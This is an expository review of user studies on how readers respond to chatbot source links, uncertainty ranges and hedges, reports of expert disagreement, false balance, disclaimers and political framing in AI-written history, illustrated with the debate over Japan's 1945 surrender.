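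People check sources more often in user studies, but still not usually. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that users hovered over or clicked a reference less than 25% of the times they could have. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems with less accurate references.

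Even people who need sources for a task open few of them. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, asked 372 people to use a chatbot to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. Each essay had to cite at least four sources. The researchers compared four ways of displaying the chatbot's sources: in a collapsible list, on cards that appeared when the mouse moved over a citation, at the end of each answer, and in a sidebar.

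Participants in every group cited more sources than they opened. Those with pop-up cards cited 5.4 sources on average but opened one only 1.2 times, though they could read a short extract on the card without opening the source. Those with the collapsible list opened sources most often, about 4.5 times, and read them for just over a minute in total. The way sources were displayed had no significant effect on trust. The sidebar seemed to help people write better essays when the chatbot cited many sources, although a language model marked the essays.

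### What people say they do and what they ask for

In surveys, people describe themselves as more careful than click records suggest. Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), and most said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking for information elsewhere or inspecting the sources. This is compatible with the click records, because someone who checks one answer in fifty does verify some of the time. Click records also exclude checks made by looking up the same question in a book or on another site.

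Checking sources does seem to help. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI answer, although they still sometimes relied on one when they shouldn't have.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine with different labels for sources or confidence. The labels slightly changed how people judged an answer, but this effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. People may find out whether gardening advice is right by following it, but a reader who asks why Japan surrendered will probably never learn whether the answer was correct, so the first impression from a list of sources may last longer.

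Few people ask for sources when a chatbot does not provide them. In *Users’ Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT’s Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025), Xue, Oh and colleagues recruited 937 American adults to use ChatGPT to prepare for an imagined discussion with neighbours. The topics included immigration, climate change, artificial sweeteners and rebuilding a highway. Of the 747 people with usable conversations, 54 (7.2%) asked for references at least once, and 1.6% of all messages contained such a request.

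These people had some reason to want sources, because they were supposed to discuss the subject with others. Some may not have asked because ChatGPT had already given them links, which it did more often on controversial topics. More educated and Democratic-leaning participants were more likely to make requests about content, a category made up mostly of requests for references. If a chatbot shows its sources only on request, most users will never see them, and those who do will tend to be better educated.

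More detailed sourcing does not necessarily change how much people rely on a model's answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for questions about academic research that breaks an answer into claims and links each one to evidence in the source documents. People trusted the model less after using this interface than after using ordinary citations, but they relied on its answers just as much.

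### What unopened links do

Much like the diplomas in Grafton's comparison, links make an answer seem a little more trustworthy to readers who never open them. Neither the number of links nor their quality seems to matter much. Some of that extra trust is undeserved, because the cited pages often do not support the claims.

Readers are unlikely to correct the mistake through experience. Suppose a reader opens one source for every hundred AI summaries she reads, and half of the sources do not support the claims beside them. She will open a bad citation about once in 200 summaries, and she may not recognize it.

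A reader who doesn't open the links also learns very little from them about a dispute, and their presence may make a one-sided answer slightly more convincing. She will know that historians disagree, and whose argument she is reading, only if the text of the answer includes the disagreement and the historian's name.

Links are worth keeping even if few readers open them, though they shouldn't be relied on alone. Google's AI Overviews reach more than two billion people, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, so many people open a source even if only a very small share check. One of them may know the subject well enough to find a mistake and tell others about it, as Henry Turner did with David Abraham's footnotes. Researchers also needed the displayed links to measure how often the cited pages support an answer.

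## Experiments on telling readers about uncertainty and disagreement

Readers who never open a link can still learn about a dispute if the answer mentions it. An answer can include a range ("between X and Y people died"), an admission of doubt ("I'm not sure") or a report of disagreement ("experts disagree"). Researchers have tested all three, mostly on health, science and official statistics. Ranges reduce trust very little, while admissions of doubt can make people ignore an answer altogether. Reports of disagreement seem to reduce trust slightly at most, but they can badly mislead readers when nearly all the experts agree.

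### Why lower trust can be a good result

In many of these experiments, a fall in trust counts as harm. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, call an effect negative if people believe a message less, find it less credible or become less willing to follow its advice. This standard is reasonable for a vaccination campaign, but less reasonable for an answer about the past.

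Suppose a reader becomes 95% sure that the Soviet attack made Japan surrender, after reading a chatbot answer that presents this as settled. Specialists disagree about it, so she is too confident. A sentence about the disagreement that lowered her confidence to 60% would help her understand the question better, but a similar sentence that made her doubt that the Soviet Union declared war on 8 August 1945 would leave her worse off. Lower trust is therefore not bad in itself. The right measure is whether a reader's belief matches the state of the evidence, and researchers can use it only if they have something to compare the belief with, such as a known answer or a count of expert opinion.

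*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* describes trials in Norway and the United States. People who learned how uncertain the evidence was that glasses protect against COVID-19 became less likely to say they would wear them. The researchers call this response logical, though a health campaign might consider it a failure, and they point out that the judgment depends on whether the aim is to inform people or to persuade them.

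Unwarranted certainty can also reduce trust later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) gave people either a confident or an uncertain announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, followed by news that it worked less well than announced. According to Gretton and Mastroianni's *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025), trust in the government representative generally fell, but less among people who had heard about the uncertainty at the start. Someone who learns from a chatbot that the atomic bomb ended the war, and later comes across Hasegawa's book, might feel misled in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

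### Ranges and vague words

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives their average ratings on seven-point scales.

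| Text | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without significantly lowering trust in it. The vague sentence cost the number a full point of trust. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. (A standard deviation measures how much people's ratings typically differ, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.)

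A vague sentence probably does more harm than a range because it leaves readers to guess how wrong the figure might be, while a range gives them limits. Both versions described the same unemployment estimate, so the two groups of readers should have been about equally unsure of it, but they were not. The experiment cannot show which group was closer to the truth.

Readers also seem to notice the presence of a range more than its width. When the researchers halved or doubled the range in the second experiment, people found the number about equally uncertain. They may not have known whether 142,000 was a wide range for an unemployment figure. Readers probably know even less about how wide a range to expect for a death toll in 1945, so an answer should state whether the range is unusually wide and why.

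Small words such as "estimated" have even less effect. In the third experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" found the figure no less certain than people who read "116,000". So if a chatbot writes "an estimated 140,000 people died in Hiroshima", most readers probably won't realize that the figure is uncertain. The same experiment suggests that it is better to give the best estimate with the range, since giving both did not significantly lower trust in the number, while giving the range alone lowered it by about half a point.

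These results hold up fairly well outside the laboratory. On the BBC's website, 1,531 readers rated an article about the unemployment rate. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure slightly less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested ranges for COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. The ranges may have slightly reduced trust in the numbers, but did not reduce trust in their source.

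The unemployment ranges reflected sampling error, but historians' figures often differ for other reasons. For example, a range that covered all the published death tolls for Hiroshima and Nagasaki could hide the disagreement about which deaths to count. A range also can't describe a dispute about causes, because there is no number to estimate.

### "I'm not sure"

A chatbot that writes "I'm not sure" is describing its own answer rather than the state of the evidence. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this wording on 404 people who answered medical questions with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers opened with "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. An impersonal opening, "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been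 due to chance.

A hedge can also make readers too reluctant to rely on an answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people would rely on an answer after different phrases. The rate was 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, and the answers came from a simulated trivia game rather than a real model. Still, the difference between 4% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. People mostly disregarded answers introduced with "I'm not sure", which would be a mistake if the model used the phrase for answers that were right half the time.

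Whether hedges help therefore depends on whether the model uses them in the right places. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers after seeing the models' explanations. The researchers measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, and readers' confidence by asking how likely each answer was to be right. Each of the 301 American participants judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

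The researchers scored models and readers in two ways. For calibration, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct:

calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

If a reader is 90% sure of each of ten answers and six are right, her calibration error is 0.3. The other score, discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

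The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination. Readers of the ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing, and they generally thought the answers more accurate than they were. Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, which readers could not have known. But that choice does not explain why readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

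In a further experiment, 179 of the participants read explanations that expressed high, medium or low confidence. Their ratings closely followed the confidence expressed. The ratings also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people spot wrong answers. A long, detailed account of a battle may likewise persuade readers for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

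Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this selected set, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, so no participant used a chatbot that hedged only when its confidence was low. Participants also did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately themselves, because they learned which answers to doubt but did not know enough to replace them. Similarly, a reader of history who learns only that an explanation of Japan's surrender is doubtful would still need to be told the other explanation.

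Hedges can only be as accurate as the model's ability to recognize its own mistakes, which is still limited. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), published scores for discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one example from the paper, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its errors to 5%. A chatbot that hedged whenever its confidence was low would therefore cast doubt on many true statements and leave some false ones unmarked. Most chatbots, however, hedge too little, partly because of how companies train them.

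For disputed history, "I'm not sure" is often the wrong message. A model can report with confidence that Frank and Hasegawa disagree about Japan's surrender, and what each of them argues. If it says only that it is unsure, the reader may think that the model lacks the answer and that a better source would settle the matter. Nobody knows what Kido told the emperor on the afternoon of 9 August, and saying so is more informative than saying "I'm not sure".

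### "Experts disagree"

Gustafson and Rice's review covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They sorted the experiments by the message people read: a known gap in knowledge, a numerical range or probability, a disagreement, or a reminder that all science may change. Most of the negative effects came from experiments about disagreement, and none of those experiments found a positive effect. Ranges and probabilities had positive effects or no effect.

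Gretton and Mastroianni describe some typical results. People who read conflicting findings about jogging or milk thought less of health research. Conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer lowered trust in scientists, and lowered it more when researchers or their findings disagreed than when a single source changed its advice.

This suggests that disagreement reduces trust more than other kinds of uncertainty do, but counting significant results is a poor way to measure how much. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the effects reported in 43 articles. Disagreement made people's attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations. Its estimated effect on credibility (−0.08) was nearly the same as that of numerical uncertainty (−0.06), and chance could explain both. Disagreement also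 made a topic seem more uncertain, by 0.41 standard deviations, which is the right effect if the experts really are divided.

Other evidence also suggests that any harm is small. Gustafson and Rice (2019) compared the four kinds of message in their own experiment. Most had no significant effect, and disagreement occasionally had a small negative one. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies of all kinds of uncertainty and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect. However, most of the studies used fictitious communicators, so people had no existing trust to lose.

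Readers' trust in experts may depend on how the experts disagree. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, an earlier review, describes a study about whether aluminium is linked to Alzheimer's disease. People found the experts less credible when half asserted a link and half denied it than when all of them agreed that the matter was uncertain. The debate over Japan's surrender has some of both, since Frank and Hasegawa give different reasons for the emperor's decision but neither has a document that proves his case. An answer that mentioned this lack of proof would explain why two careful historians can disagree, and might make readers less likely to think one of them is incompetent. This is a guess, since the study did not test such an explanation.

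The reader's own beliefs may matter too. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to lose more trust when a message cast doubt on evidence that fitted their beliefs. This would be a problem for national history, where a Russian who has celebrated Radio Day since childhood might resent a caveat about Popov that an Italian would welcome. Van der Bles and colleagues did not find a similar pattern when they tested for it with immigration figures. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less in general, but they reacted to the uncertainty much as everyone else did. However, unlike the claim that Popov invented the radio, an immigration figure does not clearly support one side.

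### Two sides that look equal

The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) tested whether false balance misleads people even when they are told how expert opinion is split. His participants read how many experts on a panel took each side of various economic questions. On some questions nearly all the experts agreed, and on others they were divided. Half of the participants saw only the counts, while the other half also read a comment from one expert on each side.

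The comments made people worse at telling settled questions from open ones. On questions where the experts mostly agreed, people who had read the two comments saw less agreement and were less likely to think there was enough to guide government policy. This happened even though they could see the exact count throughout, possibly because two arguments, one for each side, are easier to remember than a number.

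Experiments on vaccines have found the same distortion, where it could do real harm. Gustafson and Rice cite studies in which people who read messages that made vaccine safety seem uncertain became more doubtful about vaccines and thought that scientists disagreed more. This fall in belief is a bad result, because the evidence that vaccines do not cause autism is very strong. Gustafson and Rice group these studies with experiments on genuine scientific disputes, so their total of "negative" effects includes both readers who were misled and readers who may have been right to become less sure.

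An obvious remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement. Koehler's results are discouraging, because his counts were about as precise as such a statement can be, and they did not fully protect people from the effect of the paired comments. Tests of statements in words are more encouraging. Imundo and Rapp (2022) found that false balance lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement about climate change, and that telling readers about the consensus reduced this effect. Clarke and colleagues (2015) gave 181 people news articles about vaccines and autism, with or without a statement that studies had found no link and that scientists agreed there was none. The statement seemed to make scientific opinion clearer to readers, and this clarity was associated with more favourable views of vaccines. But readers became more certain that there was no link whether or not their article included the statement,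 so the statement was not the only cause of that increase.

Together, these tests suggest that a weight-of-evidence statement helps but cannot make up for giving both sides the same space. An answer about the Holocaust would be better if it described what happened and how we know, and mentioned denial only if the reader asked about it, than if it set out a denier's case and then added that historians reject it.

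Some readers may resist such statements. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study in which stronger expert agreement increased support for a policy among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among those who did not, possibly because the agreement looked like collusion. Landrum and Slater, in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, report that researchers disagree, "sometimes vociferously", about how to study the influence of consensus messages. Whether a message has worked depends on its aim. A reader who understands the consensus but still opposes the policy has learned how experts divide, so the message has failed only if it was meant to win her support.

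Koehler took his counts from a panel of economists who had answered the same questions, but there seems to be no such poll of historians on why Japan surrendered. Without a poll or a survey of the literature, a chatbot could still name the main historians on each side and say what they agree on.

Two experiments with a chatbot built at the University of Amsterdam show why false balance is tempting. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers*, reports that the researchers gave the chatbot eight headlines about climate change, four from the scientific mainstream and four that argued against climate action or called climate change a hoax. Participants, 177 in one experiment and 58 in the other, read summaries of the stories they picked and then rated the chatbot. Both groups in each experiment generally liked it, and people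 with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted it more than others did.

Everyone used the same balanced chatbot, so the experiments cannot show that balance caused the trust. Ratings of the chatbot also don't measure whether users better understood what scientists think after using it. In the first experiment, people with strong conspiracy beliefs opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative summaries but spent less time on the mainstream ones. Shreya Dubey, who led the research, warned that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could "end up legitimising misinformation". A company that judged its chatbot only by user trust would have a reason to give deniers equal space.

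### Disclaimers and partial labels

A company could avoid these choices by putting one general warning on every answer. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot or on the credibility of its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

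More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they had taken in what they were told about the data sources. Excluding those participants did not change the result, so overlooking the disclaimer does not fully explain it. A warning that covers every sentence equally gives readers no reason to doubt one more than another. The answers about sunscreen were also correct, so a large fall in trust would not have been an improvement. To find out whether disclaimers help, researchers would have to put them on a mixture of true and false answers and test whether people get better at telling which are true.

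Specific labels avoid this problem but can make unlabeled false claims more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false news headlines and put warnings on some of the false ones. The warnings made those headlines somewhat less believable. But the false headlines without warnings became more believable than they were to people who saw no warnings, presumably because readers assumed someone had checked them. The researchers call this the implied truth effect.

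In a follow-up experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines had labels, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines carried warnings, that share rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without warnings. It fell to 26.9% when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing label no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check.

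This effect could be serious for disputed history, because models report famous disputes, such as the one over calculus, much more reliably than obscure ones. A reader who has seen a chatbot flag one dispute may assume that anything it doesn't flag is undisputed. Colouring doubtful claims, as Li and Aral did, could similarly lead readers to assume that the uncoloured claims are not in doubt.

The experiment with verified headlines suggests that it would partly help for an answer to say what historians agree on as well as what they dispute. Readers would then not have to infer agreement when no dispute is mentioned. This works only if the model is right about the agreement, because a false "historians agree" would probably do more harm than no label.

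### Testing these messages on history

None of these experiments used a dispute among historians. Steyvers and colleagues came closest. Their questions included history trivia and items from a school world history test, but each of those had one correct answer.

The experiments also differ in whether they measured the accuracy of readers' beliefs. Steyvers, Kim and Pennycook and their colleagues compared what people believed with what was true, and Koehler compared it with the experts' votes. Van der Bles and colleagues mostly measured how uncertain a number seemed and how much people trusted it, and the German researchers measured trust, credibility and objectivity. The results from these last two groups are useful to anyone who fears that admitting uncertainty or disagreement will drive readers away, but they cannot show that readers understood the evidence better.

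It is hard to say how far these findings apply to historical questions. People may expect scientists to agree, and so take disagreement as a sign that something has gone wrong, but find it normal for historians to disagree. Wineburg's account of students, however, suggests that many would not find it normal. Readers may also have more at stake in a story about their own country than in one about tigers or sunscreen.

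Koehler's method would suit history because it does not require anyone to know the right answer. Researchers could ask fifty specialists on the end of the Pacific War whether the bombs or the Soviet attack did more to cause Japan's surrender, and how sure they are. Readers would then see an answer that gives one explanation, both at equal length, or both with the split among the specialists added. Afterwards they would estimate how many of the fifty chose each side. The same readers should also get a question on which the specialists are nearly unanimous, such as whether Japan could still have won the war in August 1945, to check that the wording has not just made them doubt everything.

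## Experiments on impersonal voice and framing in historical texts

Researchers were studying how impersonal prose affects readers of history textbooks long before chatbots existed. In small studies, able students took a slanted passage for plain fact, and students thought more about the history when the author wrote as "I". Much larger recent experiments with AI-written history show that the framing of an accurate account can slightly change readers' political opinions. But nobody seems to have tested whether people find the same historical account more authoritative in an impersonal voice or a personal one.

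### Textbooks that seem to have no author

The passage about Lexington that Wineburg's students trusted changes its name for the colonists twice in little more than a hundred words. They begin as "embattled farmers", become "rebels" in quotation marks when the British order them to disperse, and end as patriots without quotation marks. The passage also puts "They stood their ground" just before the British volley, which suggests that one led to the other, although it never states who fired first. No student remarked on the changing names or noticed the suggestion, and one called the passage "straight information".

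The historians and students differed most in how they read. The historians looked at who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, compared with 31% for the students. Knowing more about the Revolution does not explain why the historians did better. Two students scored higher than one of the historians on a short quiz about its people, places and laws, and a medievalist who got only a third of the answers right still saw that the passage made heroes of the colonists.

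One student at first doubted the extract from a novel by Howard Fast, but by the last document he had absorbed details from it. A historian nearly made the same mistake. He remembered reading about the colonists' battle formation, turned back to find where, and laughed: "Oh, that's from Fast! Forget it!" He could trace the detail because the documents were separate and each had an author. If a chatbot blends a novel, a textbook and a witness's letter into one paragraph, its reader can't turn back to see which of them a detail came from.

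Adults can miss a slant too. In a 1988 exercise at Stanford University, social studies teachers reviewed a textbook's account of Pontiac's Rebellion, which said the defeated Native American leader had received "generous peace terms". Most could identify the book's point of view, but several called this passage "balanced" and "objective".

Reading for the author also has risks. Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale, wrote in his diary that a British commander believed "the peasants" had fired first. Two historians took the word as an educated man's contempt for his inferiors. Wineburg points out that in 1775 it could also mean people who worked the land, so the historians may have misjudged Stiles.

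Wineburg's study is weak evidence about impersonal voice because it compared different kinds of reader on the same textbook passage, not different kinds of prose. Students may trust a textbook because their school chose it and tests them on it, however it is written. Besides lacking a visible author, most textbooks avoid words such as "perhaps" and "suggests", which historians often use, according to an analysis by Avon Crismore that Wineburg cites. Textbooks also usually leave out footnotes. A student who finds a textbook authoritative could be responding to any of these.

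### Giving the textbook an author

Researchers have to change the text to separate the effect of its voice from the effect of the reader. Paxton (1997), in *Someone with Like a Life Wrote It*, studied six high-school students as they read history written in the first person. The students thought aloud while reading, and he interviewed them. They held what he calls mental conversations with the "visible" author.

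He published a larger experiment in 2002, with thirty students aged about 15 to 17. One group read a passage from a textbook whose anonymous author wrote in the third person and revealed few personal beliefs. The other group read a similar text whose author wrote as "I" and revealed more. All the students then read six more historical documents, and each wrote an essay of one or two pages. Three students from each group thought aloud throughout.

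Students who first read the text with a visible author tended to argue with the authors they read, judge them and think more about the history. They also wrote longer essays, with a stronger sense of an audience and of their own part in the argument. If the effect is real, it matters for chatbots, because readers who think of an account as somebody's claim are more likely to ask who made it and whether others agree.

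Thirty students are too few to establish this. With fifteen in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to exaggerate it. The think-aloud evidence is weaker still, because it comes from only six students. If three of them would have talked back to any author, whatever they read first, chance would still put all three in the visible-author group one time in twenty.

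The two texts were also similar but not identical, so the one with a visible author may have been livelier. Longer essays are not necessarily better. Most importantly, the experiment measured how students read and wrote, not how far they thought the text settled the question. Arguing with an author may lead a reader to trust him less, or to like him and trust him more.

### Two events, four accounts

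The best experiment on AI-written history has far more participants, but it tests framing instead of voice. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a campaign that students began in 1968 for courses on the histories and cultures of people of colour. It led universities to create Ethnic Studies departments.

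Each participant read about both events in one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of political opinions drawn from survey data. All the AI accounts were factually accurate.

After each account, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged the scores for the two events.

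| Account | Average opinion (1–5) | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations | Chance that a random reader scores higher than a random Wikipedia reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| Default AI | 3.57 | +0.14 | about 54% |
| Liberal AI | 3.67 | +0.28 | about 58% |
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.13 | about 46% |

The chances in the last column follow from the differences if scores are roughly bell-shaped, and 50% would mean no difference. All three differences are statistically significant but small. The default account raised the average by only a tenth of a point. That would hardly matter for one reader, but it could matter if millions read accounts with the same tilt.

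The comparison with Wikipedia does not show which text was slanted. If Wikipedia's account leaned slightly to the right, an even account would also have produced more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did. The default AI text and the Wikipedia text could also differ in nonpolitical ways, such as readability. Fewer such differences could affect the comparison between the liberal and conservative versions, because the same model wrote both. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart, or about 0.4 standard deviations, which is good evidence that emphasis and wording can move opinions even when every fact is right.

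Those two versions came from deliberate instructions, but most people who ask about a strike get something like the default account. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default accounts of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, also tended to have a liberal framing, even without the instruction to act as a historian. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the tilt may be different in current ones.

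### Readers who already had a side

Readers' politics affected how they responded to the slanted accounts. The liberal version made opinions more liberal by about 0.2 points among liberals, moderates and conservatives alike. The conservative version had a significant effect only among conservatives, whose opinions moved 0.17 points to the right. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write as a conservative may have conflicted with the model's own tendencies. The result could reflect a weaker text rather than greater resistance among liberal readers.

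The default account had a significant effect when the researchers compared all its readers with all of Wikipedia's, but not within any of the three groups. This may be because each group is smaller, which makes a difference of a tenth of a point hard to detect. But the researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis to measure how well the data fit there being no effect, and found moderate support for no effect in each group. If there were no effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives, there could be none in the population they make up. So there may be a very small effect in all three groups, or the overall difference may be partly due to chance. The evidence that deliberate framing changes opinions is therefore stronger than the evidence that an ordinary ChatGPT answer does.

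The experiment also did not test whether impersonal prose made the framing more effective. Wikipedia and ChatGPT both usually write history impersonally, and no group read the same tilted account from an author who admitted to a point of view. Such an account might have changed opinions just as much, or it might have changed them less because readers would have been on their guard. Shu and colleagues also measured opinions about strikes and curricula, but not whether readers thought the account was authoritative or the history was settled. Someone can become more sympathetic to strikers while knowing that historians disagree about them.

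### What readers remembered

The same research group also tested what people learn from AI-written history in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. A second experiment compared AI accounts of both events with Wikipedia's. Shu and colleagues appear to have measured opinions in this second experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence about readers.

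In both experiments, people who had read the AI account scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on factual questions than people who had read the human one. That gives a random reader of the AI account about a 63% chance of outscoring a random reader of the human account. The first experiment favoured the AI, because the AI's instructions included the test questions and their answers. The second was fairer, because the researchers chose questions that people could answer from any of the texts.

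People who read the AI accounts may have scored higher than those who read Wikipedia because the AI writing was clearer. The AI accounts had shorter sentences and scored as easier to read. Telling people that AI had written the text made no significant difference to their scores. Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also scored higher than readers of Wikipedia, and readers of the conservative version scored slightly higher than readers of the other two AI accounts.

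This is a real benefit, and a good reason not to treat plain, fluent prose as a fault. But participants answered the questions straight after reading, so the results don't show how much they would remember a week later. A test of facts also cannot detect framing. Readers of the liberal and conservative accounts could get full marks on the strike's dates and numbers yet disagree about whether the strikers were right. Their scores also wouldn't show whether they knew that another account was possible.

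### Do people think machines are impartial?

Readers might find a chatbot authoritative because it is a machine, regardless of how it writes. The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people assume a machine has the qualities they associate with machines, such as accuracy and a lack of personal interests. If readers apply it to chatbots, an answer about Hiroshima from ChatGPT should seem more impartial than the same answer from a person.

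Some older experiments support this. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when researchers credited them to AI rather than to people. But the early work on the heuristic studied news recommendation systems, which do not argue with anyone, so it may not apply to chatbots.

In *Artificial Influence?*, Natasha Goel and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Everyone discussed that belief with ChatGPT for up to five rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to ChatGPT, some that they were talking to an expert, and others that they were talking to another survey participant who disagreed with them. The conversations made people less certain of their beliefs in all three groups,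 and 29% of participants switched to the accurate view.

In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), messages labeled as ChatGPT's were not significantly more persuasive than messages labeled as an ordinary person's, but messages labeled as an expert's were. People who thought AI was objective and knowledgeable were not significantly more persuaded by the ChatGPT label either. If people gave machines special credit for impartiality, that label should have made the messages more persuasive. Goel concludes that the content of the messages may matter more than who people think wrote them.

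Ballot and colleagues found that a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory less when it was labelled as AI, although they had expected the label to help. Their 554 British and American participants believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 and debated it with the chatbot for three rounds, apart from a control group who talked about something else. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 percentage points among people who knew they were talking to AI, and by about 13 among people who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, by about half a standard deviation.

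The difference in persuasion may be partly an artefact of who was excluded. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and there was no equivalent group to remove from the AI condition. Those who remained had all believed a false story about who was talking to them, so they may have been easier to persuade. The researchers acknowledge this risk.

Within the AI group, people who thought machines were better than humans at such discussions also saw the chatbot as more neutral and changed their minds more. This fits the machine heuristic, but the researchers asked about that belief only after the debate, so people may have rated machines highly because the chatbot had already convinced them.

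A larger experiment on an everyday subject also counts against the heuristic. The German researchers who tested a disclaimer on a chatbot's answers about sunscreen later showed similar answers to 1,059 adults and credited them to either a chatbot or a scientist. People found the scientist more objective and more trustworthy. On a seven-point scale, the average trust rating was 5.64 for the scientist and 5.11 for the chatbot, so people still tended to trust the chatbot.

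### Labels, ratings and influence

Other experiments also find that people rate a text lower when they think AI wrote it. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) trusted comments with a human label more than comments with an AI label. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label made an article seem less accurate to a probability sample of British adults. But earlier experiments on such labels had mixed results, and Li and Aral found that people trusted an AI answer about as much as the same text shown as an ordinary search result.

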